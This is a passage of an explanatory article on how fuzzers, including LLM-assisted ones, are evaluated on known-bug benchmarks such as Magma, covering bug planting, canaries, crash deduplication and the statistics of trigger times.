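# What Magma and other known-bug benchmarks can show about AI-driven vulnerability discovery

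## What is a fuzzer, and why test it on bugs that are already known?

A fuzzer is a tool that tests software by running it on very large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for faults. This method, called fuzzing, is crude but effective. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects, has found and helped to fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities since 2016.

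Researchers often propose new fuzzers, and since about 2024 many of the proposals have given part of the job to a large language model. The obvious way to find out whether the model helps is to run the new fuzzer and an older one, then count the bugs each finds. But a fuzzer delivers only inputs that make a program crash, and it is hard to tell how many bugs caused those crashes. Known-bug benchmarks exist largely because of that difficulty. They are sets of programs whose bugs are already known, so a tool can be scored on the ones it triggers.

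### The fuzzing loop

Most modern fuzzers follow the same procedure, which Klees, Ruef and colleagues set out in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), a critical study of how researchers compare fuzzers. In outline:

1. The user supplies a seed corpus, a set of files to start from. For an image library these might be a few small, valid pictures. The fuzzer puts them in a queue.
2. The fuzzer picks a file from the queue and mutates it. It may flip bits, add small numbers, overwrite a field with a value that often causes trouble (such as −1), delete or duplicate a block, or splice two files together.
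3. It runs the target, the program under test, on the result.
4. If the run exercised code in a way that no earlier run had, the mutated file joins the queue. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the file as a finding.
5. It returns to step 2 and goes on until time runs out, which in research usually means after 24 hours.

Step 4 makes a fuzzer coverage-guided. The compiler adds code to the target that records which jumps between blocks of code took place during each run and roughly how often. A mutated file that gets past one more check than its parent becomes a parent itself, so small advances accumulate. Some checks are still hard to pass, such as a comparison of four input bytes with a fixed value, which a random guess satisfies about once in four billion tries. One remedy is to split the comparison into four single-byte comparisons, so that the fuzzer can make progress one byte at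 a time.

Many targets are libraries, which run only when another program calls them. A driver is a small program that takes the fuzzer's bytes and passes them to the library. LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation calls the place where the bytes enter the fuzzing entrypoint. The choice of driver affects the scores because it limits which parts of the library a fuzzer can exercise. One library may need several drivers, and Magma, a benchmark of real bugs in real programs, has eleven for the cryptography library OpenSSL alone.

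The other piece is the sanitizer, a compiler add-on that stops the program when it detects a fault. Without one, many faults pass unnoticed. For example, a program that reads beyond the end of an array crashes only if it touches memory that the system has not assigned to it. AddressSanitizer, the most common sanitizer, catches such reads and the use of memory that the program has already released. According to Clang's *AddressSanitizer* documentation, the target typically runs at half speed with it, so the fuzzer tries fewer inputs in the same 24 hours.

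### AFL++ as the yardstick

Researchers evaluate a new fuzzer by comparing it with an existing one. For years that was AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), the tool that made coverage feedback popular. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that 53 compared against AFL and 14 against its successor, AFL++. By the time work on AFL++ began, AFL had gone 18 months without maintenance while other groups published improvements to it. Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *AFL++*, combined many of those improvements in one tool and said they hoped it would become the new baseline.

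AFL++ is a demanding baseline. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three standard fuzzers on the current version of their benchmark. AFL++ triggered 40 bugs, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. But AFL++ can be configured in many ways. Fioraldi and colleagues tested some of its built-in techniques and found that each helped on some targets and hurt on others. So beating AFL++ on one program is weak evidence that a fuzzer will beat it on another, and readers of a comparison need to know which options AFL++ ran with.

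### Many crashes, few bugs

Suppose a program copies its input into a buffer without checking the length. Any input that is too long may crash it, and a fuzzer can produce thousands of crashing inputs in an afternoon. These crashes all come from one bug, which a single length check would fix. Sorting thousands of crashes by hand is tedious, so fuzzers and researchers group them automatically, mostly in one of two ways.

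AFL distinguishes crashes by the route the program took. It counts a crash as "unique" if the run included a jump that no earlier crash had included, or lacked one that all earlier crashes had shared. A program can reach the same faulty line by many routes, so AFL can count one bug several times. *The afl-fuzz approach*, from the manual of AFL's successor AFL++, acknowledges that this inflates the count somewhat early in a run, but says the inflation "should quickly taper off".

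The other method, stack hashing, treats two crashes as the same bug if the last few functions active at the moment of the crash match, usually the last three to five. This can overcount or undercount bugs. Suppose one function corrupts a piece of text and passes it to a second, which passes it to a third, where the program crashes. If two different parts of the program call the faulty function, a comparison that goes back far enough to include those callers counts one bug as two. If another function also corrupts text and passes it to the second function, a comparison of only the last two functions counts two bugs as one.

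Klees and colleagues measured how inaccurate these methods are. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small utility that turns the encoded names in compiled C++ programs back into readable ones, with AFL and with AFLFast, a variant that puts more effort into rarely taken paths. Because mutation is random, they ran each fuzzer in many separate 24-hour trials. On another program, a single AFL trial found more crashing inputs than a single AFLFast trial (about 1,200 versus about 800), but AFL's median over 30 trials was lower (400 versus roughly 1,250). The cxxfilt trials produced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule counted as unique.

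Developers kept fixing bugs in cxxfilt after that version, and Klees and colleagues used those fixes to work out which bug caused each crash. They built the program after every later change to its source files, 812 versions in all, and ran every crashing input on every version. When a change stopped an input from crashing the program, they attributed the crash to the bug fixed by that change. They compiled each version with sanitizers to detect bugs that were still present but no longer caused a crash, and they read the relevant changes by hand to check that each fixed only one bug. One change contained five fixes, so they split it.

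Nine bugs remained. The newest version still crashed on 98 inputs, and four others stopped crashing for no reason the experimenters could find, but these exceptions hardly affect the result.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
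| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |

That makes more than 6,000 "unique" crashes per bug. The ratio somewhat overstates AFL's error, because AFL removes duplicates only within a trial and this total pools all the trials. Klees and colleagues estimate about 500 per bug within one trial, which is still far too many for a bug count. Stack hashing did far better but still gave 595 groups for the nine bugs. It also lost bugs, because about 16% of the hashes belonged to more than one bug. Bug G, which only two inputs triggered, had no hash of its own, so a researcher who kept one crash per hash could have discarded it without knowing it existed.

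In the table, bugs B, D and E account for about 98% of the crashes. Every trial found these three, but none found all nine bugs. A crash count therefore mostly measures how often a fuzzer hits the easy bugs again, while a good run may differ from a mediocre one by only a few inputs.

Counting bugs instead of crashes can change the result of a comparison. On crashes, AFLFast beat AFL by a margin that chance would almost never produce (a p-value of about one in ten billion). On bugs, its lead was slight, and the p-value was 0.066, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. That doesn't prove the two fuzzers equal, and more trials might well have confirmed a small advantage, but the crash count made the evidence look much stronger than it was. Klees and colleagues made this comparison on only one program and left open whether others behave alike. Schloegel and colleagues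 later re-ran MemLock, a 2020 fuzzer that looks for memory exhaustion, and traced its crashes on three targets to their causes. MemLock had significantly more unique crashes than AFL but had found three bugs, one fewer than AFL.

### Benchmarks with an answer key

Few research groups will rebuild a program 812 times for each comparison. Many instead run their fuzzers on current software and count the new bugs, but then nobody knows how many bugs were there to find. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues argued in *LAVA* (2016) that without known bugs, neither the makers nor the users of a tool can measure how much it misses. Developers also fix bugs as people report them, so a fuzzer tested later has fewer left to find. The counts are also doubtful. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue that fuzzing papers had claimed as discoveries, and could confirm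 only 43% as valid and either fixed or acknowledged. Another 26% were not yet public, so the true share may be higher.

A benchmark does the work of identification once, for everybody. The main kinds differ in where the bugs come from:

- LAVA-M consists of four small Unix utilities into which a program automatically inserted 2,265 artificial bugs, all of a single simple type.
- The Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used programs written for the purpose with flaws inside, 131 of them in the 2015 qualifying round that MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive preserves.
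- Magma, which Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer introduced in *Magma* (2020), puts real bugs that developers had already fixed back into newer versions of the same programs, originally 118 bugs in seven programs.
- ARVO archives the buggy versions themselves: 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 projects, each of which a researcher can rebuild and set off with a stored input.
- FuzzBench, a Google platform, scores fuzzers chiefly by how much code they cover, which requires no known bugs, though it can count bugs as well.

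Klees and colleagues leaned towards real programs with known bugs because they thought results there were more likely to carry over to ordinary software. Magma uses such programs, and at least 45 papers have used it since its release. Klees and colleagues also thought that seven programs, the median in the evaluations they surveyed, were too few to represent software in general, and guessed that 25 might be more suitable. Magma began with seven and now has nine. They also warned that once a fixed set of programs comes into common use, tools may acquire tricks that work only on those programs.

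### Where a language model comes in

A language model can be used at several points in the fuzzing loop. The simplest is the beginning, where it supplies the starting files, as in *SeedAIchemy* (2025). Because the model was trained on a lot of text about file formats, it may produce valid, varied files that a user would otherwise have to collect. It can also help with mutation by proposing changes based on what the input means, as in *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025).

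A third option is to have the model write an input generator, a short program that produces thousands of structured files. The model then runs only occasionally, while the generator runs at full speed. According to the literature review *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026), G2Fuzz uses a model to write new generators of images, audio files or PDFs when AFL++ stops making progress, and leaves local mutation to the fuzzer. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) also covers generators, and distinguishes them from drivers, which turn raw bytes into calls on the program. Models can write drivers too, but Magma comes with its own, so a comparison that uses only those drivers doesn't measure how well models write them.

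The model can also steer the fuzzer towards a place in the code that the user has chosen. This is called directed fuzzing, and it is useful when, for example, a recent change to the code looks risky. *Fuzzing* (2025) introduced RANDLUZZ, a tool in which a model helps produce inputs that reach the chosen place and suggests mutations suited to it. *SeedSmith* (2026) uses a model to write starting files for the same purpose.

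Finally, the model can act as an agent that reads the source code, works out where a bug might be and writes an input to test the idea, with or without a fuzzer. CyberGym, a benchmark for AI agents in security, draws on ARVO, so it tests agents on archived bugs that fuzzers originally found.

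## How does Magma plant a bug and record that it was triggered?

Magma puts fixed bugs back into newer releases, a method Hazimeh and colleagues call forward-porting. Some other benchmarks use old releases that still have their bugs. That is easier, but an old release contains every bug fixed since, and whoever prepares it may overlook some of them. In a new release, the only known bugs are the ones put back. Each comes with a canary, a short piece of code that records when a run reaches the bug and when its fault condition holds. Unknown bugs remain, but triggering one doesn't count towards a fuzzer's Magma score.

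### From a fix back to a bug

People port each bug by hand, starting from a bug report and looking for the developers' fix. Magma has no strict rules about which bugs qualify, but according to HexHive, the laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL that maintains Magma, the team favoured recent reports and those marked critical.

The porter then has to isolate the lines that fixed the bug. One change may fix several bugs, and reverting all of it would bring back bugs that nobody meant to plant. A single bug may also have needed several changes because the developers' first attempt missed some cases. For about two thirds of the original 118 bugs, the fix lay within a single function or block of code, and the other fixes were spread over up to five functions or blocks.

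Next, the porter restores the faulty code in the new release and works out what condition the program's data must meet for the fault to occur. The discussion in the bug report often helps, since developers tend to explain what went wrong. The porter writes the condition as a true-or-false expression, sometimes adding a variable to carry a value to where the expression uses it.

Hazimeh and colleagues illustrate the result with an invented function that divides one number by the product of two others. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

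```
magma_log(42, (a == 0) | (b == 0));
x = c / (a * b);
```

The bug is in the second line, which crashes the program if the product is zero. Suppose the developers had fixed it by adding a check that exits the function early if a or b is zero. The porter would delete that check and reuse its condition in the canary, which is the first line. The number 42 identifies the bug, and the vertical bar means "or". The canary comes before the division because the division may crash the program.

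Even in this example, the expression doesn't match the bug exactly. The numbers are 32-bit integers, so a product that is too large wraps round and can come out as zero although neither factor is zero. The program would then crash without the canary recording a trigger. HexHive describes the opposite error in real bugs. Developers' fixes often exclude more inputs than those that cause a crash, so a canary based on the fix can record a trigger when nothing crashes. Later changes to the program may also prevent a crash that the bug would once have caused.

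Two third-year undergraduates without security experience added more than 60 bugs to Magma in one semester, averaging less than 1.8 hours per bug. But porters don't have to show that an input can trigger a bug before they add it. Hazimeh and colleagues left most of that checking to the fuzzers, because writing a triggering input by hand takes expert knowledge of both the file format and the program. HexHive argues that a tool to automate porting would take five to ten person-years to build, and that people would still have to check its output.

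### A canary without a branch

If the canary were an ordinary if-statement, it would add branches to the program, and a coverage-guided fuzzer would treat each new branch as progress. For example, if a bug needed two conditions at once, an input that met only one of them would take a new path through the canary. The fuzzer would then keep that input and mutate it further because of a branch that the original program doesn't have.

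Magma avoids this by running the same instructions whatever the outcome. The expression is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the canary adds that number to a counter of triggers and 1 to a counter of visits. Neither addition requires a jump, so a fuzzer that records jumps records the same ones whether a run triggers the bug or only reaches it.

C's usual "and" and "or" operators would add an unwanted jump, because the program skips the second half of a condition when the first half determines the result. Magma therefore computes both halves every time, either in hand-written machine instructions or with operators that never skip, like the vertical bar in the example.

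The canary is still detectable. A tool that follows data through the program might notice the extra memory accesses, and Hazimeh and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment without canaries to see whether the results change. A language model that reads the source code can see the canary however the branches are arranged.

A bug that writes beyond the end of a buffer may overwrite a value that another canary checks. That canary would then record a second bug that the input could not have triggered without the first. To prevent this, Magma stops all canaries from counting after the first trigger in a run, until the next run starts. An input that triggers two bugs therefore gets credit only for the earlier one.

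While the fuzzer runs, a separate program called the monitor reads the counters at regular intervals (every five seconds in the 2020 evaluation). It therefore records when the fuzzer first reached and first triggered each bug, even if the fuzzer detected nothing.

### Triggered but not detected

A fuzzer can easily trigger a bug without detecting it. One of Magma's bugs in the image library libpng lets two references to the size of an image's colour table give different values. The program doesn't crash, and no sanitizer can detect the fault without a definition of the correct result. In the 2020 evaluation, all seven fuzzers triggered this bug within two minutes on average, but none of them would have reported it in ordinary use.

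To measure detection separately, Magma has a mode in which the canary stops the program as soon as the fault condition holds. The fuzzer treats this as a crash and saves the input. The experimenter then runs the saved inputs on a copy of the program compiled with AddressSanitizer and checks which ones still produce an error report. A count of triggered bugs omits this second step, so it includes some faults that the fuzzer's user would never have learned about.

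### Three versions and two baseline tests

Magma began with seven targets: the image libraries libpng and libtiff, the XML library libxml2, the PDF library Poppler, OpenSSL, the database SQLite and the programming language PHP. Version 1.2 added the audio library libsndfile and the scripting language Lua. Hazimeh and colleagues chose targets from the projects OSS-Fuzz supports, and many of the drivers also come from OSS-Fuzz. The two baseline tests in the table ran for 24 hours per trial.

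| Version | Targets | Bugs | Fuzzers tested | Bugs reached | Bugs triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0 (2020) | 7 | 118 | 7 | 74 | 43 |
| v1.2 (2021) | 9 | 138 | – | – | – |
| v1.3 (2025) | 9 | 127 | 3 | 77 | 43 |

The 2020 test is now mainly of historical interest. Hazimeh and colleagues ran seven mutation-based fuzzers on every target, each in ten one-day trials and then ten one-week trials, which took 200,000 processor-hours in all. No single fuzzer triggered more than 37 bugs in the one-day trials. The best were Honggfuzz and MOPT-AFL, a variant of AFL that adjusts how often it uses each kind of mutation. AFL++ was hardly distinguishable from AFL on most targets. All seven fuzzers consistently found the same 17 easy bugs. Of the 43 triggered bugs, 19 took more than 20 hours on average, counting a trial that never triggered the bug as 24 hours.

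By 2025 the targets had changed so much that the patches for 57 of the 138 bugs no longer applied. For v1.3, Hazimeh and colleagues moved all nine targets to recent releases, repaired broken patches and retired 11 bugs. They also found 246 newly published vulnerabilities in the targets, but the update seems to have added none of them, because v1.3 has 127 bugs, which is the original 138 minus the 11 retired. The bugs in v1.3 would then all date from 2021 or earlier, although the targets are recent releases.

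In the v1.3 test, Honggfuzz and libFuzzer added only three bugs to the 40 that AFL++ triggered. Those 40 are a useful baseline for anyone who claims to improve on AFL++. The test is less useful for ranking the three fuzzers, because the paper doesn't report the number of trials, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary if the test were repeated. The total matches the 2020 total only by coincidence, since the bugs, releases and fuzzers were different.

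Hazimeh and colleagues report that the fuzzers reached 91% of the repaired bugs and triggered 34%. They count 57 repaired bugs, although 46 would fit better with the 11 retirements. With either count, the fuzzers reached fewer than half of the bugs that had needed no repair, which is a little odd. One possible reason is that someone had to examine each broken patch and find a suitable place for it, whereas a patch that still matched the program's text may have gone in without anyone checking whether a run could still reach it.

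Bug counts from Magma v1.2 and v1.3 can't be compared, so readers need to know which version a result comes from. HexHive's *getting started* page directs new users to v1.2.1, so even a recent paper may have used the older bugs and releases.

### Hard or impossible

In the v1.3 test, no fuzzer reached 50 of the 127 bugs. At least one fuzzer executed the code containing another 34, but none met the fault condition. These 84 bugs may be hard to trigger, or there may be no input that can trigger them in the new release, in which case every fuzzer will miss them.

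Some untriggered bugs are just hard to trigger. In the week-long trials in 2020, fuzzers triggered seven bugs that none had triggered in a day. MOPT-AFL reached one of these, a SQLite bug, in about 17 minutes, but triggered it in only some of the week-long trials. All seven fuzzers reached a libtiff bug that Magma labels AAH018, usually within a few hours, but none triggered it in a week, although the original bug report included an input that did.

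AAH018 also shows how later code changes can make a hard-to-trigger bug impossible, or nearly impossible, to trigger. Libtiff's developers corrected how the library handled the size of certain images and removed an option that let its copying tool continue despite errors. After that, reverting the original fix was no longer enough for the old input to trigger the bug.

*Evaluating the maintainability of forward-porting vulnerabilities in fuzzer benchmarks* (Riom, Houy and colleagues, 2025) tested forward-porting, which means restoring vulnerable code in newer releases, on 32 of Magma's vulnerabilities. Each had an input that triggered the bug in the old, vulnerable release but not in the fixed one. After the vulnerable code was restored, these inputs still triggered 24 of the 32 bugs in releases close to the ones Magma originally used, and 17 in the latest releases.

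A quarter of the known inputs already failed on releases from around the time of Magma's launch, and almost half failed on releases from a few years later. Of the 15 failures in the latest releases, three happened because the program would not compile with the old code in it, and two because the developers had removed the tool that the input was meant for. In the other ten, the program read the input and finished normally.

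Riom and colleagues searched the projects' histories for the changes responsible. About half of these changes had added or improved the checking and processing of input. A fuzzer may still reach the planted bug after such a check is added, but the data that would cause the fault no longer gets that far. Other obstacles were trivial. One libtiff bug failed only because the developers had added two characters to a variable's name.

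Riom and colleagues revived nine of the 15 bugs by undoing one to three later changes for each, which brought the total to 26 of 32. They gave up on the other six when the number of changes or files became too large. The work took over a year, and finding a single change that blocked a bug could take a week, so keeping an old bug working can take far longer than the 1.8 hours it took to plant one.

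Reviving a bug can also damage the benchmark. Two of the Lua bugs could not be in the same release because the code that revived one conflicted with the code for the other. Reviving one of them also made Lua fail most of its own tests. A fuzzer run on such a program is no longer being tested on realistic software, which was the reason for using real programs.

Riom and colleagues chose bugs for which a working input was public, so their sample may not represent the rest of Magma. They also point out that one failing input doesn't prove that a bug can't be triggered, since a variant of that input might still work, so 15 is an upper limit on the number of bugs that had really become impossible to trigger. A much smaller study, *Investigating the Effectiveness of Forward-Porting Bugs*, found that only one of 22 vulnerabilities in three libraries could still be triggered in the latest release,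 and two were reachable. The gap between one in 22 and 17 in 32 is too wide to be due to chance, and the choice of bugs and the skill of the porters probably both contribute to it. Haroon Elahi and Guojun Wang's 2024 article, *Forward-porting and its limitations in fuzzer evaluation*, addresses the same problem.

Impossible bugs don't bias a comparison between two fuzzers, because neither fuzzer can trigger them. But they leave fewer bugs on which the two can differ, which makes a real difference harder to establish. They also make percentages almost meaningless. The 43 bugs triggered in 2020 were 36% of all the planted bugs, but 80% of the 54 for which Hazimeh and colleagues had a triggering input.

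### The proof-of-concept mode

The obvious remedy is to keep, for every bug, an input that triggers it in the current release. Magma was slow to do this. Its published material included 19,739 crashing inputs from the original evaluation, but Riom and colleagues found no record of which bug or driver each one belonged to, so they had to look for inputs elsewhere.

Magma 1.3 introduced a proof-of-concept mode that lets maintainers and users build a central collection of inputs that trigger bugs, along with the resulting crash logs. Each bug in the collection is known to be triggerable, so a fuzzer that fails to trigger it has missed a bug it could have found. This answers much of the criticism of forward-porting, but only for the bugs in the collection.

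*Maintaining Magma*, an undated poster about this work by Vaccino, Liu and Payer, lists only seven finished proofs of concept and five in progress, with the rest left for later. Vaccino's summary for the Laidlaw Scholars Network, under the same title, adds that the project also removed bugs that proved impossible to trigger. Some of those bugs probably remain, since version 1.3 retired 8% of its bugs, while Riom and colleagues had to abandon 19% of theirs even though someone had already published a working input for each.

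In 2020, most of the inputs that confirmed bugs came from the fuzzers under test, so the confirmed bugs are likely to be ones that fuzzers such as AFL and Honggfuzz can find. Hazimeh and colleagues accept that this may bias the benchmark, but don't consider it a problem, because any tool that triggers a new bug adds to the confirmed set. It does matter for an LLM-assisted fuzzer that is good at finding the bugs older fuzzers miss. Those bugs count as unconfirmed until the tool triggers them, so an evaluation restricted to bugs confirmed beforehand would leave them out.

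## What do bug counts and trigger times measure?

Ten trials on the 138 bugs of Magma 1.2 produce 1,380 records per fuzzer. Each record shows when the fuzzer first reached the bug and when it first triggered it, if it did either. Researchers summarize these records in a few numbers, and their choice of numbers can determine which fuzzer ranks first.

### Reached, triggered and detected

A fuzzer reaches a bug when an input runs the faulty code, triggers it when the data also meets the canary's fault condition, and detects it when the fuzzer registers the fault. Hazimeh and colleagues score the three separately because a single count doesn't show at which step a fuzzer gets stuck.

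A long gap between reaching and triggering a bug means that the fuzzer gets to the faulty code but without the data needed to trigger the bug. All seven fuzzers in the 2020 test reached an OpenSSL bug labelled MAE115 within about 15 seconds. Six of them averaged more than 20 hours to trigger it, counting a failed trial as 24 hours, and one of those six, AFL++, never triggered it within a day. The seventh, SymCC-AFL, which adds to AFL a component that calculates which input values would satisfy the program's checks, averaged about ten hours.

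The only difficulty with the Poppler bug JCH209 was reaching the buggy code. MOPT-AFL reached it after about 14 minutes and triggered the bug almost at once, while the other six fuzzers never reached it in a day. A language model might help with reaching bugs, by writing files that use a neglected feature, or with triggering them, by proposing awkward values for a familiar one. Readers need both the time to reach a bug and the time to trigger it to tell which the model did.

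A fuzzer may reach a bug because files in the seed corpus already run the faulty code. Every fuzzer then reaches that bug in the first few seconds, as Hazimeh and colleagues pointed out in an early version of their paper. Very small differences in time are meaningless because the monitor read the counters only every five seconds. Counting the bugs reached also measures nearly the same thing as branch coverage, but only at the places where somebody has planted a bug.

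The gap between triggering and detecting depends largely on the sanitizer. A wrong result, as in the libpng bug with two colour-table sizes, may cause no failure, and a program that runs out of memory may fail long after the fault. The 2020 test ran every fuzzer's crashing inputs through AddressSanitizer, so the detection scores partly measure that tool.

When Magma's canaries are set to stop the program, they act as a perfect sanitizer without slowing the program. The early version of the paper therefore warns against using this mode for only one side of a comparison. Otherwise, a fuzzer that uses its own fault detection would be compared with one that has every fault detected for it.

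### Bugs per trial and bugs in all trials

Suppose two fuzzers each run three times on a program with five planted bugs:

| Fuzzer | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Mean per trial | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 |

B has the higher mean, but A has the higher pooled count, which includes every bug that at least one trial triggered. Both rankings are valid. B is the better choice for a single run, since it will probably find four bugs rather than three, but someone who runs many copies for months may prefer A because its runs keep finding different bugs.

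The two counts treat rare successes very differently. If a fuzzer has probability p of triggering a bug in any one trial, that bug adds p to the expected mean. To the expected pooled count over n independent trials it adds

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If a fuzzer has a 0.1 probability of finding a bug in each of ten trials, that bug adds an expected 0.1 to the mean count per trial and 0.65 to the pooled count, which is the number of distinct bugs found across all trials. The pooled count therefore grows with the number of trials, and comparing one fuzzer's total over 20 trials with another's over ten is unfair to the second. Each fuzzer also has only one pooled count, which doesn't show how much the result would vary if somebody repeated the experiment.

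The 43 bugs triggered in the 2020 test are pooled across ten one-day trials and all seven fuzzers, so a bug counts even if only one fuzzer triggered it once. Only Honggfuzz triggered the Poppler bug AAH050, and its average time was 23.71 hours, which one success after about 21 hours and nine failures would give. In the early version of the paper, AFL++ triggered five bugs in libtiff over ten trials but averaged only 3.4 per trial, and Hazimeh and colleagues called its performance inconsistent.

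### When some trials never trigger the bug

Finding a bug in a minute and finding it in a day both add one to a fuzzer's bug count, but trigger times show the difference. However, many trials end without triggering the bug. Statisticians call the trigger times in these trials censored, because they are known only to be longer than 24 hours.

Suppose a fuzzer triggers a bug in two of ten trials, both times after 12 hours, and the other eight trials stop at 24 hours without triggering it. Averaging only the successes gives 12 hours, which is too low because it ignores the eight failures. A fuzzer that triggered the bug in more trials could even have a worse average, if the extra successes came late.

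Hazimeh and colleagues instead use a survival function, S(t), the probability that the bug is still untriggered at time t, and estimate it with the Kaplan-Meier method. The curve starts at 1. Each time trials trigger the bug, the method multiplies the curve by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of trials that trigger it at that moment and n is the number that were still running without a trigger just before. In the example, the curve stays at 1 for 12 hours and then drops to 0.8.

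The area under this curve up to a cut-off τ is the restricted mean survival time:

```
RMST(τ) = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ
```

If every trial runs for the full period, this is just the average trigger time with each failure counted as τ. For the example it is

```
(2 × 12 + 8 × 24) / 10 = 21.6 hours
```

The figure of 21.6 hours is the user's average wait in a 24-hour run before the bug turns up or time runs out, not an estimate of how long the fuzzer would need to find the bug. HexHive's online table of the week-long trials shows "1w" where no trial triggered the bug, which readers could easily mistake for a bug that takes a week to find. The neighbouring entry "6d" may stand for nine failures and one late success.

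An estimate of the full time needs an assumption about what happens after the trial stops. HexHive's summary report describes an expected time-to-bug that allows for failed trials and fits an exponential distribution to the times. This distribution assumes that the fuzzer has the same chance of triggering the bug in every hour in which it hasn't yet done so. The report gives the method only in words, and Magma's own calculation may differ in detail, but the standard estimate for censored data is

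```
total time spent without a trigger / number of triggers
```

In the example, the ten trials spent a total of 216 hours before triggering the bug or stopping, and two triggered it, so the estimate is 108 hours. That is five times the restricted mean of the same data. The estimate is also very uncertain because only two trials succeeded, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 30 to about 890 hours. If no trial succeeds, the formula divides by zero and gives no finite estimate.

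The assumption of a constant chance is doubtful too. A coverage-guided fuzzer builds on earlier progress, so a bug may be out of reach for the first few hours and easy to trigger later. The fuzzer may also get stuck, and then running longer helps less than the formula implies. The restricted mean avoids this assumption, but it depends on the cut-off. Suppose one fuzzer always triggers a bug after one hour and another never does. The ratio of their restricted means is 24 in one-day trials and 168 in one-week trials. A reported speedup, including the average that SeedSmith's developers give, is hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off and how many trials failed.

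A longer trial can change which fuzzer looks best. In the 2020 test, Honggfuzz was generally the faster fuzzer on the first day, but in the week-long trials MOPT-AFL triggered 11 bugs that Honggfuzz never triggered. Trigger times also depend on the driver. When Hazimeh and colleagues timed one libtiff bug through two drivers, every fuzzer triggered it sooner through the driver written for fuzzing than through a general-purpose copying tool.

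### Could the difference be chance?

The usual test for comparing two sets of trials is the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every trial of one fuzzer with every trial of the other. U is the number of pairs in which the first fuzzer does better, counting each tie as half. If the fuzzers were equally good, U would tend to be close to half the number of pairs. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. The test suits bug counts because it doesn't require them to follow a bell curve.

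Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the Vargha-Delaney effect size, written Â12. It estimates the probability that a random trial of the first fuzzer beats a random trial of the second, with ties counting half:

```
Â12 = U / (n₁ × n₂)
```

A value of 0.5 means no difference. By convention, 0.56 is a small effect, 0.64 a medium one and 0.71 a large one. Values below 0.5 favour the second fuzzer, and the corresponding thresholds are 0.44, 0.36 and 0.29.

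In the invented example, every trial of B found four bugs and every trial of A found three. B wins all nine pairs, so Â12 is 1, the highest possible value. But the exact p-value is 0.1, because with three trials each, one fuzzer or the other would win every pair by chance one time in ten even if there were no difference between them. No result from three trials per fuzzer can therefore pass the usual 0.05 threshold. The next table gives the number of pairs a fuzzer has to win to pass it, assuming no ties.

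| Trials per fuzzer | Pairs | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | Equivalent Â12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | impossible | – |
| 5 | 25 | 23 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 100 | 77 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 400 | 273 | 0.68 |

Ten trials per fuzzer are enough to establish a difference that appears in nearly every run, but often too few to detect a subtler one. Even an observed effect size of 0.71, large by convention, isn't significant with ten trials. So "no significant difference" after ten trials is weak evidence that two fuzzers are equally good.

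Ten trials establish even less about a single bug. If a new fuzzer triggers a bug in four of ten trials and AFL++ in none, Fisher's exact test, which suits yes-or-no results, gives a p-value of about 0.09. With five, it falls to 0.03. A fuzzer that misses the bug in all ten trials could still have as much as a 26% chance of triggering it in the next one (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). A claim that an LLM-assisted fuzzer found a bug that AFL++ "cannot find" therefore needs many more trials, or an argument for why AFL++ gets stuck.

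Neither U nor Â12 measures how many more bugs a fuzzer finds. A fuzzer that finds one extra bug in every trial gets the same Â12 of 1 as one that finds ten extra. Papers that give only p-values and Â12 values leave out the difference in bug counts, which most users would want.

Running many tests also makes some false positives likely. The 2020 evaluation compared seven fuzzers, or 21 pairs, on each of seven targets. With 147 tests at the 0.05 threshold, about seven could have been significant even if all the fuzzers were equally good. The broad findings probably still hold. Honggfuzz and MOPT-AFL beat the others significantly on three targets each, and FairFuzz, a variant of AFL that concentrates on rarely executed branches, did significantly worse on libxml2, OpenSSL and PHP. A single significant result on one target is less certain.

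The results for AFL++ on libtiff are a good reason for that caution. In the early version of the Magma paper, Hazimeh and colleagues reported that AFL++ had the lowest mean of all the fuzzers, and that the difference was significant. In the current version, they report that it had the highest mean, again significantly, and they don't explain the reversal. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, so something in the set-up had probably changed between the two experiments. A significance test accounts for random variation between trials under one set-up, but it can't show whether a different timeout or fuzzer version would have reversed the result.

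Running more trials doesn't remove the effect of which programs a benchmark includes. For *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 18 Magma drivers, with 20 trials of 23 hours each. They split the drivers at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers by bugs found on each half, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over many such splits, the agreement was weak on FuzzBench and moderate on Magma, where they define moderate as a value between 0.40 and 0.69.

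Half a benchmark is less reliable than a whole one. A standard correction for this, which Madadi and colleagues mention but don't apply, would raise values in the moderate range to between 0.57 and 0.82 for the full set. That's respectable, but two fuzzers ranked next to each other could still swap places on another set of programs of the same size.

### How often does a fuzzer find the same bug again?

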